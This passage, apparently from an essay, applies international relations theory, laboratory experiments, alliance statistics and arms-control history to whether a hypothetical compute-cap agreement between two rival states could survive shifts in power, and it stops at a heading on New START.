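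### What rules add

The calculation assumes that B detects a breach at once. If B needs an extra year to notice, A collects 5 twice, and A then complies only if d is at least 0.71. Information therefore matters a good deal, and Keohane considers supplying it the most important thing international rules and organisations do.

Keohane borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones, so they offer low prices, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments likewise discount a promise if they can't see how seriously the other side means it. Keohane thinks openness has an advantage, even though American officials often complain about leaks, because foreigners can judge whether Washington intends to keep its word. A closed government may be just as sincere and still find nobody willing to rely on its promises. If B is a one-party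 state, it may have to accept more inspections than A to be believed as readily.

Rules also link issues together. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. An import quota might be worthwhile if considered alone. But it would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules at the time, and other members might then close their markets to the country's semiconductors. The government has to weigh the gain on nuts and bolts against losses elsewhere.

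Keohane uses reputation to address a weakness in this account, which is that retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Each victim of a small violation would rather leave the punishing to someone else, and when Keohane wrote, GATT's members had used its retaliation provisions only once, without much effect. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak deterrent, since the violator bears only a small part of the damage, which falls on everyone. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms the violator alone, because other governments will offer it worse terms next time, or none.

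Finally, rules are hard to replace. Governments often put up with rules they would not choose today because negotiating new ones might fail. The officials who run the arrangements also get to know their foreign counterparts, which makes further agreements easier. Keohane draws on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among large firms, in which it takes much worse conditions to break up an established arrangement than to prevent a new one. Keohane concludes that international rules are easier to maintain than to create.

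His main evidence is that the trade and monetary organisations founded under American leadership after 1945 outlived American dominance. But the United States followed monetary rules that constrained it for only some years, then broke them unilaterally on 15 August 1971. Most of his cases also concern trade, money and oil among friendly countries that had done business together for decades. A and B would start with few such ties, and a new pact would not yet have built up much value for them to lose.

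### A breach that ends the game

Repetition deters a breach only if the other side can still respond afterwards. Suppose that a secret training run above the cap has a chance q of giving A a permanent advantage worth 5 a year, and otherwise leads to mutual breach at 1 a year. With d at 0.9, compliance is worth 30. A successful breach is worth 5 now and 45 later, and an unsuccessful one 5 now and 9 later. On average, breaching is therefore worth

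5 + 45q + 9(1 − q) = 14 + 36q

This exceeds 30 once q is above about 0.44. If q were zero, breach would be worth only 14, so A would comply.

Greater patience does little to hold the agreement together. For any d of at least 0.5, the critical value of q is 1 − 1/(2d), which never reaches one half, because patience gives more weight to a permanent advantage as well as to permanent cooperation. The size of the advantage matters more. If it were worth 10 a year, A would breach once q passed 0.20. A's fear of losing control of the larger system raises the threshold by making the advantage less attractive.

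Linked issues help somewhat here. If a breach also made A lose trade worth 1 a year, starting the following year, the critical value of q would rise from 0.44 to 0.69. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to insist that the trade continue. If A expected to keep the trade whenever its breach succeeded, the critical value would be only 0.56.

Keohane recognised both limits, though only in footnotes. He noted that reputation restrains a government only when its actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. He also noted that where states cannot usefully resort to force, no sudden violent act will end their dealings early. Both conditions mostly held among the trading partners he studied. A decisive advantage in AI would remove most of the conditions that let repeated dealings sustain cooperation.

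This suggests that A and B should worry less about how harshly to punish a breach than about how likely a breach is to succeed. A penalty that applies only after A has won will not deter A. Inspections that catch a forbidden run in its first weeks lower q, provided B can still stop the run or match it.

### A leader that binds itself

A state that is ahead but expects others to catch up has a motive to accept limits. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied what the winners of major wars did with their new power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary strength into an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does so by binding itself to institutions that restrict what it can do, and in return the others commit to rules that suit it.

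Ikenberry finds early signs of this strategy in 1815 and the fullest version after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It tried to keep as much freedom of action as possible, but the institutions still set some limits on its power. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, because constitutions "limit the returns to power". A party that wins an election can govern but can't abolish its opponents, so they can accept defeat.

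A might offer B a similar bargain while A is seven months ahead. It could open its own data centres to inspectors, guarantee B a supply of advanced chips, and give B an equal vote on any revision of the cap. In exchange for giving up part of its lead, A would be safer later, because B would accept reporting rules that would still bind it after it caught up.

The bargain depends on what both sides expect. Ikenberry notes that if weaker states think the leader will decline, they may prefer to wait for better terms, so B might refuse because it is confident of catching up. A also has to expect some decline, because a leader that expects to stay ahead forever has no future weakness to insure against. Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes binding institutions more likely, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. But if A thinks a decisive advantage is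 within reach, a bigger lead could make it less willing to bind itself.

Ikenberry also argues that democracies are better able to make commitments that stick, so his theory supports agreements between A and its allies more than a pact with an authoritarian B. He does describe one case involving an authoritarian rival. Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO, he argues, partly because Western institutions made Western countries less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. The case is encouraging because the Soviet Union was losing ground to its rivals and did not lash out. However, its leaders were also trying to reform a failing economy and had few good alternatives.

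### Self-interested democracies

Power changes hands regularly in a democracy. Rawls nevertheless thought that a democracy would be unstable if its citizens supported it only out of self-interest, and he used his treaty between two states to explain why. Jacqueline Basu's *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (*American Political Science Review*, 2021) disputes this using formal models of self-enforcing democracy.

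In the political scientist Adam Przeworski's version, the losers of an election accept defeat because they expect to win often enough in future and because fighting would harm them. Winners hold the next election because too many people would resist if they cancelled it. Barry Weingast, also a political scientist, explains why citizens would resist even when the government is abusing someone else. If they don't help today's victims, those victims won't help them when they are abused themselves. Democracy can last in these models without anyone valuing it for its own sake, but each person has to expect enough others to defend it.

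Basu infers that such a democracy needs citizens with "equitable" self-interest, who restrain themselves to keep a valuable relationship going. "Rivalrous" self-interest, which ignores the effect on others, would undermine the democracy. According to Basu, Scott Hershovitz argued in 2000 that well-designed institutions could make a self-interested democracy stable, and that Rawls's demand for reasonable citizens was therefore unnecessary. Basu holds that cooperative habits are still essential and that self-interest can supply them.

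Part of Basu's argument is true by definition. A self-enforcing democracy is one in which every major group has enough reason to comply whether or not it holds office, so the democracy survives a change of government. The models show that such a democracy is possible and what it requires, but not that every democracy founded on self-interest will be self-enforcing. Basu accepts that unforeseen events can still break a self-enforcing democracy.

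She also defends democracy by distinguishing it from treaties. In a democracy, the agreement itself creates the power to govern and sets the rules for passing it on, so citizens accept it expecting governments to change. The power of states, by contrast, rises and falls for reasons outside their treaties, so Basu's reply mostly does not answer Rawls's original example of the two states.

Even in a democracy, a shift in military strength is more dangerous than a change of government. Fearon's working paper *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) turns Przeworski's argument into a simple model in which two parties, the rich and the poor, can each try to seize power permanently. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of what they are competing for, and the rich would have a 70 per cent chance of winning it. The rich will accept elections if they expect to win at least 56 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.7),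 and the poor will accept them if the rich win no more than 76 per cent, so democracy holds if the rich win 60 per cent. If a new weapon then raises the rich's chance of winning a fight to 80 per cent, they will want to win at least 64 per cent of elections and will no longer have a reason to accept the results.

In this example, the agreement can survive the rich gaining and losing office many times, but one change in who would win a fight can end it. A and B have no office to win or lose, so the only shift they face is the more dangerous one, a change in who would win a fight.

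### What could replace elections and protest

Fearon considered Przeworski's model incomplete because the parties could share power just as well by tossing a coin. His own explanation is that elections help people act together. Each citizen sees only a little of what the government does and won't risk protesting alone. In the published version, Fearon (2011) stresses that a known electoral calendar gives everyone the same signal. If the government cancels an election or blatantly rigs it, everyone learns at once that it is time to resist.

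A and B could create similar signals by fixing dates for inspections and declarations of their computing power. If A blocked an inspection due on 1 March, nobody would have to argue about what the refusal meant. If only two states are involved, however, B learns only what it may already suspect. The signal is more valuable if other countries have promised to respond, because, like Fearon's citizens, none of them wants to punish A alone.

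Countries that supply chips, chipmaking equipment or energy could then act as the protesters. They would have a motive under Weingast's reasoning, because a state that lets A exploit B may be exploited next. But they may also depend on A for protection, or hope to share in its success. And protest restrains a ruler in Fearon's model only because enough protesters can remove him. If A no longer needed foreign suppliers and could defeat any coalition, there would not be enough protesters to restrain it.

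Rival powers have no obvious substitute for the regular turnover that elections bring. A and B might take turns in the lead, but no timetable guarantees this, and whichever is ahead can use its lead to stop the other from ever overtaking it.

### Renegotiation and escape clauses

Because new rules are hard to build, Keohane expects dissatisfied governments to try to change the existing ones before abandoning them. This makes a pact somewhat adaptable, but willingness to renegotiate can also make the threat of punishment less credible. After a breach, A and B each get 1 a year, and both would gain by complying again and getting 3. If A expects B to forgive it after one year of mutual breach, then at d = 0.9 breaching is worth 30.2 and complying only 30. Two years of punishment would reduce the value of breaching to about 28.6. B therefore has to be willing to forgive A eventually, but not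 so soon that A expects to gain by breaching.

An escape clause lets a government under unusual pressure suspend its obligations for a while without breaching the agreement, if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance, such as compensating its partners. It then goes back to complying. In a 2001 article on trade agreements, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled governments that cannot predict when domestic industries will demand protection. They found that escape clauses can make agreements both easier to reach and more durable. The penalty must be high enough to discourage routine use, but low enough that a government in real difficulty will accept it instead of leaving the agreement.

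The repeated game gives a rough range for the penalty that an escape clause should carry. Suppose the gain from exceeding the cap jumps from 5 to 25 in one exceptional year, and such years are too rare to affect the value of the future. Without an escape clause, A breaches, because 25 now and 1 a year afterwards is worth 34, against 30 for complying. With a clause that carries a penalty of f, A can take the 25, accept the penalty, and return to cooperation, which is worth 52 − f. A prefers this to a breach if f is below 18. In an ordinary year, using the clause is worth 32 − f, so A complies instead if f is above 2. Any penalty between 2 and 18 therefore keeps the agreement going.

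Escape clauses suit tariffs better than training runs. A government can lift a tariff when the crisis is over, but an AI system trained above the cap remains available, and so does whatever its makers learned from building it. An escape clause for the cap could therefore give A a lasting advantage for a single payment. A and B could more safely use one for procedures. For example, either side could postpone an inspection for a month if it accepted a more thorough one afterwards. But a clause designed for temporary pressure can do little about a permanent change in strength, which would require a new bargain.

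### Whether institutions only mirror power

The realist John Mearsheimer rejected most of this in his 1994 article *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He argued that powerful states design institutions to preserve or increase their own power, so institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. In his view, the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO only reflected that balance. He also criticised institutionalists for worrying about cheating but neglecting relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that both sides would honour because its rival would gain more from it and could later use that advantage against it.

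If Mearsheimer is right, the rules of an AI pact will last only until the stronger side wants different ones. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in 1995 that governments would hardly spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference. They added that institutions can ease worries about relative gains by showing each side what the other is getting. But this could also make A more worried, since accurate figures might show that B really is gaining faster.

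Ikenberry appeals to what happened after the Cold War. Mearsheimer and other realists had expected the Western alliance to weaken once the Soviet threat disappeared. A decade later NATO still existed, and relations among the United States, Europe and Japan remained stable although American power had grown enormously. Some realists answered that the United States was too strong for anyone to oppose. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's study of restraint by victorious powers but doubted that binding institutions could explain as much as Ikenberry claimed.

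The persistence of NATO counts against the prediction that alliances dissolve with the threat that created them. It is a weaker test of whether institutions can restrain a rising power, because the United States had founded the institutions, led them, and gained from the shift in power. In Keohane's account of 1971, the United States was a leader in relative decline. It discarded monetary rules it found too burdensome, but the International Monetary Fund, which had grown up around those rules, carried on. A and B might similarly lose their cap but keep the inspectors and the joint committee, which could then try to negotiate another cap.

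## Experiments and statistics on agreements under shifting power

Caring about the future helps rivals cooperate in Keohane's account of repeated dealings, but it makes a declining state more willing to fight in Fearon's model of preventive war. How much a government cares about the future is hard to measure, so several researchers have tested Fearon's idea in laboratories, where they can control how much the future matters to participants.

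### A foreseen shift in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's model into a game for 72 students. A computer paired them anonymously and made one the rising player and the other the declining player. In each round the rising player proposed how to divide a dollar. If the declining player rejected the offer, each lost 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. Both players knew that the rising player had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance from the second round on.

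After each round, the computer randomly determined whether the pair would play another, with a 70 per cent chance for half of the students and 30 per cent for the rest. This chance stood in for patience, since players have less reason to care about a round that will probably never happen.

With a 70 per cent chance of another round, a declining player who forces the lottery at once can expect about $2.13. Accepting is worth about $1.56 even if the rising player offers the entire first dollar, because later offers will be low. The model therefore predicts that declining players will reject every first offer. With a 30 per cent chance of another round, the lottery is worth 80 cents, and they should accept any first offer of about 73 cents or more.

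Each student played the eleven others in the session, then played all of them again. The table gives the share of first-round offers that declining players rejected.

| First-round offers | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first set of matches | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second set | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first set | 24% | 43% |
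| Offers of 70 cents or more, second set | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers in the second set, the longer future raised the rejection rate by 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Among generous offers the gap was 26 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The generous offers are also the better test, since students in both groups rejected nearly every offer of less than half.

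The rising players caused many of the breakdowns in the group with the shorter future. In the second set they offered 63 cents on average, well below the 73 cents that would have kept the peace according to the model. A deal that both sides should prefer can still fail because the stronger side offers too little.

The students' choices moved in the direction the model predicts, but many agreements survived a shift in power that was large enough, in theory, to break all of them. In the group with the longer future, declining players accepted 39 per cent of the generous offers in the second set, although they would have earned more on average by rejecting them.

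The experiment also gave every pair the same shift in power, from 30 to 70 per cent. The results therefore show that a longer future makes a given shift more dangerous, but not how much danger the shift itself adds, which matters for A and B. According to the model, a rise from 30 to about 46 per cent would have been enough to cause a breakdown in the group with the longer future. Tingley left tests of smaller shifts to later work.

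Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) came closer to measuring the danger of the shift itself, with experiments designed to separate the effect of the commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When a power shift was coming, adding private information made no significant difference. To check the realism of these results, Quek compared them with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War and found them consistent.

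The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that secrets are harmless. But if the finding holds for states, openness alone would not save the pact between A and B, which would also need a way to slow or offset the shift in power.

### Conflict between equals

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, ran a similar experiment in which neither player was in decline. They paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, as equals. The players in each pair competed for a prize of 100 points a round, and each had to spend 30 points a round on what amounts to arms. If both chose to split the prize, each was left with 20 points a round for as long as the match lasted.

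Either player could instead force a fight, which each had a 50% chance of winning. The fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize, so the winner made 40 and the loser lost 30. From the next round on, the winner took all 100 points and no longer needed arms, while the loser got nothing. Students chose once per match, knowing how likely the match was to continue after each round. The first two rows of results in the table show the average payoff from each choice, and the last two show what the students did.

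| | No further rounds | 50% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of splitting, if both split | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Value of fighting | 5 | 55 | 155 |
| Choices to fight | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Matches settled peacefully | 51% | 13% | 8% |

Fighting is the better choice once the chance of another round is above one third, and most students seem to have understood this. Thirty-nine of the 72 fought more often at both of the higher probabilities than when there was only one round, as predicted. Another five never fought and three always did. The predicted pattern held for 35 of the 52 students who could explain afterwards why a longer match made fighting more attractive, but for only 4 of the other 20.

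Even with no future at stake, only about half the matches ended peacefully. Players chose to fight about a quarter of the time, and either player could start a fight alone. If A and B each independently had a one in four chance of breaking the cap for some foolish reason, the pact would have a 56 per cent chance of surviving.

These players were equally strong and would have stayed so if neither had fought. Most of their agreements still failed when the future mattered, because a single fight could settle the rivalry for good. A and B would be in a similar position if they were equally strong but each thought that breaking the cap might bring a decisive advantage, so their pact could fail even if the balance had not shifted.

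In this game, peace was unattractive partly because each side had to spend 30 points a round on arms. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, if each had to spend only 5, fighting would be the better choice only if the chance of another round exceeded three quarters. A pact that lets A and B spend less on their rivalry could thus do more to keep the peace than one that only keeps them equally strong at great expense. The two economists point out that such savings require enforceable long-term agreements about arms, which rivals usually can't make.

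The fight in this experiment also destroyed a fixed amount, whatever the players spent. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same experiment, treats this as unrealistic because better-armed rivals do more damage. It argues that cooperation is more likely if the destruction depends on the arms involved. That would help A and B if they believed a breakdown between two advanced AI powers would be worse than one between two backward ones.

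### Students and governments

Average earnings for the students in these experiments ranged from about $17 to $34. Experimenters can defend such small stakes by arguing that the models depend on the pattern of the payoffs, not their size, and that the laboratory reproduces that pattern. This is a fair defence of the experiments as tests of a model, but it doesn't show what officials would do when a mistake could kill people. They might be more cautious than students, or they might calculate more carefully and so behave more like the players in the model.

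Tingley expects people with experience of shifting power to follow the model more closely, and suggests trying the game with military officers. His own results show that experience can matter. Across all offers, the two groups rejected nearly the same share in the first set of matches and differed only in the second. A and B won't be able to practice eleven times, but they can hire people who have studied the problem.

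Tingley tested whether teaching could replace practice by giving the version with the longer future to students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 per cent more likely to reject a first offer. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect on rejections.

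The games also leave out nearly everything that Horton and Keohane think makes real agreements last. The players were anonymous and had no shared institutions, no other dealings with each other and no reputation to protect. The experiments are therefore a good test of a pact that rests only on a balance of power, but they don't test whether inspections or habits could make such a pact last.

### Expected shifts and preventive war

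Statistical studies examine real governments, whose expectations about future power are hard to measure. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* reports that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. This finding agrees with Fearon's model and the experiments, and is probably the most direct statistical evidence that a foreseen shift is dangerous. However, the paper's forecasts are calculated from data and may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

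Measuring power is a bigger problem for applying such research to AI. A standard measure in political science, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Most of these change slowly. If A's engineers found a training method that doubled its lead over B, all six figures could stay the same. An index like this could rate two states as equal in a year when both governments believed that one had moved decisively ahead.

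Starting a war is also a much more drastic step than training an AI system above a cap. Because wars are rare, a state's risk of being attacked can rise severalfold and still be small in any given year. Governments break agreements far more often than they go to war, so an estimate of the risk of war cannot simply be converted into the risk that A or B will leave the pact.

### Alliances kept and broken

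Research on military alliances comes closer to measuring broken promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states fulfil their alliance commitments in war about 75 per cent of the time. Earlier work was more pessimistic, according to *Previous commitments & future promises*, a conference paper that reviews this research.

Long argues in *A Winning Proposition?* that whether a state honours an alliance depends on what has changed since it signed. This fits Rawls's treaty example well, but relative strength is only one of the things that can change. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. In non-democracies, decisions to end alliances early were associated with the arrival of new leaders who drew their support from different groups in society than their predecessors had.

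This is a warning for A if B is an authoritarian state. B's present rulers might depend on technology firms that profit from stable relations, while their successors might depend on generals who resent the inspections. The pact could then fail even if the balance of power had not changed. This also makes the effect of power shifts harder to measure, because an economic collapse or a lost war can weaken a country and bring down its rulers in the same year.

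A state can also break an alliance that no war has tested. Leeds and Savun study this kind of failure in *Terminating Alliances*. It is closer to the situation of A and B, who would have to decide every day, not only in a crisis, whether to respect the cap. An alliance that ends early hasn't necessarily failed, since its members may have replaced it with a better one. *Premature Alliance Termination* therefore examines why states renegotiate alliances as well as why they abrogate them. A study that counted both as breakdowns would treat the peaceful revision that Carr wanted as proof that treaties don't last.

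Non-military treaties fail for different reasons. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen proposes that governments withdraw from treaties in two ways, pragmatic and principled, and that political trust and the treaty's legal character influence both.

None of these agreements is quite like the pact between A and B. Allies usually have a common enemy, so each has some reason to welcome the other's growing strength. The stronger ally may decide that it no longer needs help, but the weaker one doesn't normally expect it to attack. Between rivals, the same gain in strength is a threat. The 75 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often rivals would keep an AI pact, and the alliance data may not reflect the fear that drives preventive action.

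### States sign what they expect to keep

Another weakness of treaty statistics is that governments choose which treaties to sign. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* cites an argument from formal theory that alliances are burdensome to form, so leaders tend to form only those they are likely to honour. Because of this selection effect, the agreements that would have failed most quickly were never signed and are missing from the data.

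Suppose a hundred pairs of states each consider a pact. Sixty expect no large shift in power. They all sign, and six of their pacts fail. The other forty expect a large shift, and if they all signed, thirty of their pacts would fail. Because they anticipate this, only the ten pairs with the best other reasons to comply sign, and three of those pacts fail. A researcher who studied the seventy signed pacts would find a failure rate of 30 per cent with a shift and 10 per cent without one. The shift would seem to add 20 percentage points to the risk of failure, but the difference would have been 65 points if all hundred pairs had signed.

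Governments can also choose terms to suit their expectations. Two states that expect their relative power to shift in ten years may sign a five-year treaty. The treaty will expire on schedule and look stable, but it will have lasted only because they arranged for it to end before the shift.

Past behaviour also affects which leaders appear in the data. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, the political scientist Douglas Gibler found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. This finding supports Keohane's claim that a bad reputation is damaging, and it means that later samples contain fewer of the leaders most likely to cheat.

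Selection can also make alliances look less reliable than they are. An aggressor has reason to attack countries whose allies seem unlikely to help, so weak alliances may be tested in war more often than strong ones.

If A and B sign a pact, that is some reason to expect it to last, because each presumably thought it would be worth keeping. But both can sign because each expects to be ahead next year, and at least one of them will be wrong. The harder AI progress is to forecast, the less one can infer from their signing about whether the pact can survive.

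### Whether agreements last only while the balance holds

In both the experiments and Bell and Johnson's study, a foreseen shift in power made conflict more likely. But these results don't provide an estimate for A and B, because the 26-point gap in Tingley's experiment measures the effect of a longer future on students who all faced the same shift, and the alliance figure covers failures of every kind.

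These studies also don't mainly support Rawls's version of the objection, in which a pact ends after power has shifted. In Tingley's game, the declining player decides whether to fight before the shift, while the odds still favour him. Bell and Johnson likewise studied attacks on states whose strength was expected to grow. In Fearon's model, if a pact survives the shift, the two sides go on dealing peacefully on terms that suit the stronger one.

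The claim that an agreement lasts only while the balance holds is too strong if taken literally. Many of Tingley's students made peace despite a shift in power that should have ruled it out. Equal power is also not enough to preserve an agreement, since McBride and Skaperdas's equally matched participants usually fought when victory would be permanent. For A and B, a belief on either side that acting first could settle the contest for good is more worrying than a change in the balance.

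## Four arms agreements whose balance of power changed

Statistics can show how often agreements fail, but rarely why a particular one failed. The history of arms control gives more detail about the reasons, because treaties usually set out how a party can leave, and governments that leave usually explain why. The parties' relative strength changed during the life of each of these four agreements.

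| Agreement | Parties | Main terms | In force | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Fixed ratio of capital ships | 1923–1936 | Two years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Limits on missile defences | 1972–2002 | Six months |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea | Since 1972 | Six months |
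| New START | United States, Russia | Equal limits on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Three months |

The Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and New START all fixed relative strength by limiting weapons. The Washington treaty limited capital ships, which were battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the 1920s. The Incidents at Sea Agreement let both navies build what they liked and only tried to prevent accidents. The pact between A and B does some of each, since its cap limits strength and its warnings help prevent accidents.

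### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a pace that strained their budgets. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty's stated aims were to preserve peace and reduce "the burdens of competition in armament" (preamble, in San Diego State University's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which set a 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies.

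Japan had good reasons to accept the smaller share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States had far more industry, so in an unlimited race Japan would probably have had far fewer than three ships for every five American ones. The Americans also promised not to strengthen their bases in the Philippines and Guam, which limited the threat their larger fleet posed in Japanese waters.

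The treaty allowed for changing circumstances. Under Article XXI (copy at the National Library of New Zealand), any party that thought a "change of circumstances" had materially affected its security could call a conference to reconsider the terms. The article also provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 or until two years after any party gave notice, whichever was later. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time for the treaty to lapse at the end of 1936.

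Japan's relative strength had risen by then, because it had built nearly up to its treaty limits while the United States had fallen well short of its own. But this can't be the main reason Japan left, because the treaty was still restraining the United States, which, as Katō had understood, could outbuild Japan several times over.

Domestic politics explains more. The historian Sadao Asada traced a long struggle inside the Japanese navy between officers who accepted the ratio and a "fleet faction" that considered it humiliating and dangerous. The struggle grew worse after the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. The treaty also barred the parties from starting replacement battleships until 1937, according to the text at NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. A nationalist fatally wounded the prime minister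 who had accepted the treaty, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. By 1934 the fleet faction had forced its leading opponents out of the navy.

New technology also played a part. The Japanese navy was planning battleships nearly twice as heavy as the 35,000 tons the treaty allowed, and hoped the Americans would be slow to match them because ships that size could not fit through the Panama Canal. Cheating mattered less, since no country left the treaty over the Japanese cruisers that exceeded its weight limit.

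The largest power shift came after the treaty had lapsed. In 1940 the US Congress approved a fleet that Japan could not hope to match. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their navy, then about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, would be only about 30 per cent as strong by 1944. This forecast helped persuade Japan to attack while it still had a chance, which is the preventive motive in Fearon's model. Here the end of the treaty helped cause the dangerous shift, which reverses the causal order in Rawls's argument.

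Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936 without Japan. It dropped the ratios but kept limits on the size of ships. Its preamble added the aim of exchanging information about naval construction, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

### Two agreements from the same week

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972 and the ABM Treaty the next day. Both agreements began from the same balance of power and required the same notice of withdrawal. The Soviet Union was catching up at the time. It had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, though fewer warheads, and was turning a coastal navy into one that could operate around the world.

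The ABM Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles because a state that could shield itself from retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. As amended in 1974, the treaty allowed each side only one defended area with a hundred interceptor missiles. It had no expiry date. A joint commission would consider any changes in the strategic situation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and either side could leave if extraordinary events endangered its "supreme interests".

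The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more immediate problem, dangerous encounters between Soviet and American forces at sea. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other's formations and barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The two governments agreed to warn mariners of dangerous exercises, report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them. The agreement renewed automatically every three years.

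The balance then shifted toward the Soviet Union and later back toward the United States. The US Navy shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to about 530 in 1980 while the Soviet fleet improved. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia's economy contracted by roughly 40 per cent within a decade, and much of the old Soviet fleet went to scrap.

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice under Article XV of the ABM Treaty, and the American withdrawal took effect six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The withdrawal seems to fit Rawls's argument in one respect, because Russia's weakness meant that the United States risked little by leaving. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The Soviet Union had once said that American withdrawal would be grounds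 for leaving START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. But Russia stayed in START and negotiated a further agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It did abandon START II, which had never taken effect.

Russia's weakness doesn't explain why the United States left the treaty when it did. Russia had been at least as weak for most of the 1990s, when President Clinton kept the treaty and tried to have it amended. The American motive for leaving had changed since then. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against "rogue states" and terrorists. Improved interceptors made such a defence seem more feasible, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the United States left to develop and deploy one. Many Republicans had also disliked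 the treaty since President Reagan proposed a large missile shield in 1983, and their party won the presidency in 2000. The most plausible reading is that the United States left because of third states and domestic politics, though the power shift had also removed a reason to stay.

The treaty had survived other strains. In 1976 the United States shut its only interceptor site while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow, as the Federation of American Scientists records. This left the two sides unequal in the weapon the treaty limited, but a hundred interceptors could not have stopped thousands of warheads, so the inequality gave neither side a reason to leave. The treaty also survived cheating, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989 when it acknowledged that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The joint commission could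 not impose sanctions, but it gave the two governments somewhere to raise such complaints.

The naval agreement outlasted both the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union. During the October 1973 Middle East war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without a serious accident. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. In the 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that dangerous harassment had become less common but had not disappeared.

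Russia inherited the agreement and had good reasons to keep it. A weak navy can't easily replace a damaged ship, and a strong navy also benefits from avoiding collisions because it has more ships at sea. Neither side could have become stronger by leaving. The agreement also required very little of them. It didn't even set a minimum distance between ships, because the two navies couldn't agree on one.

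The agreement survived even though not everyone complied. In 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic. Other dangerous encounters fell outside the agreement, which covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the Americans claimed a right of passage. The Soviet captains were using the risk of an accident to assert their borders, so we can't assume that both sides always want to avoid accidents.

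### The life and afterlife of New START

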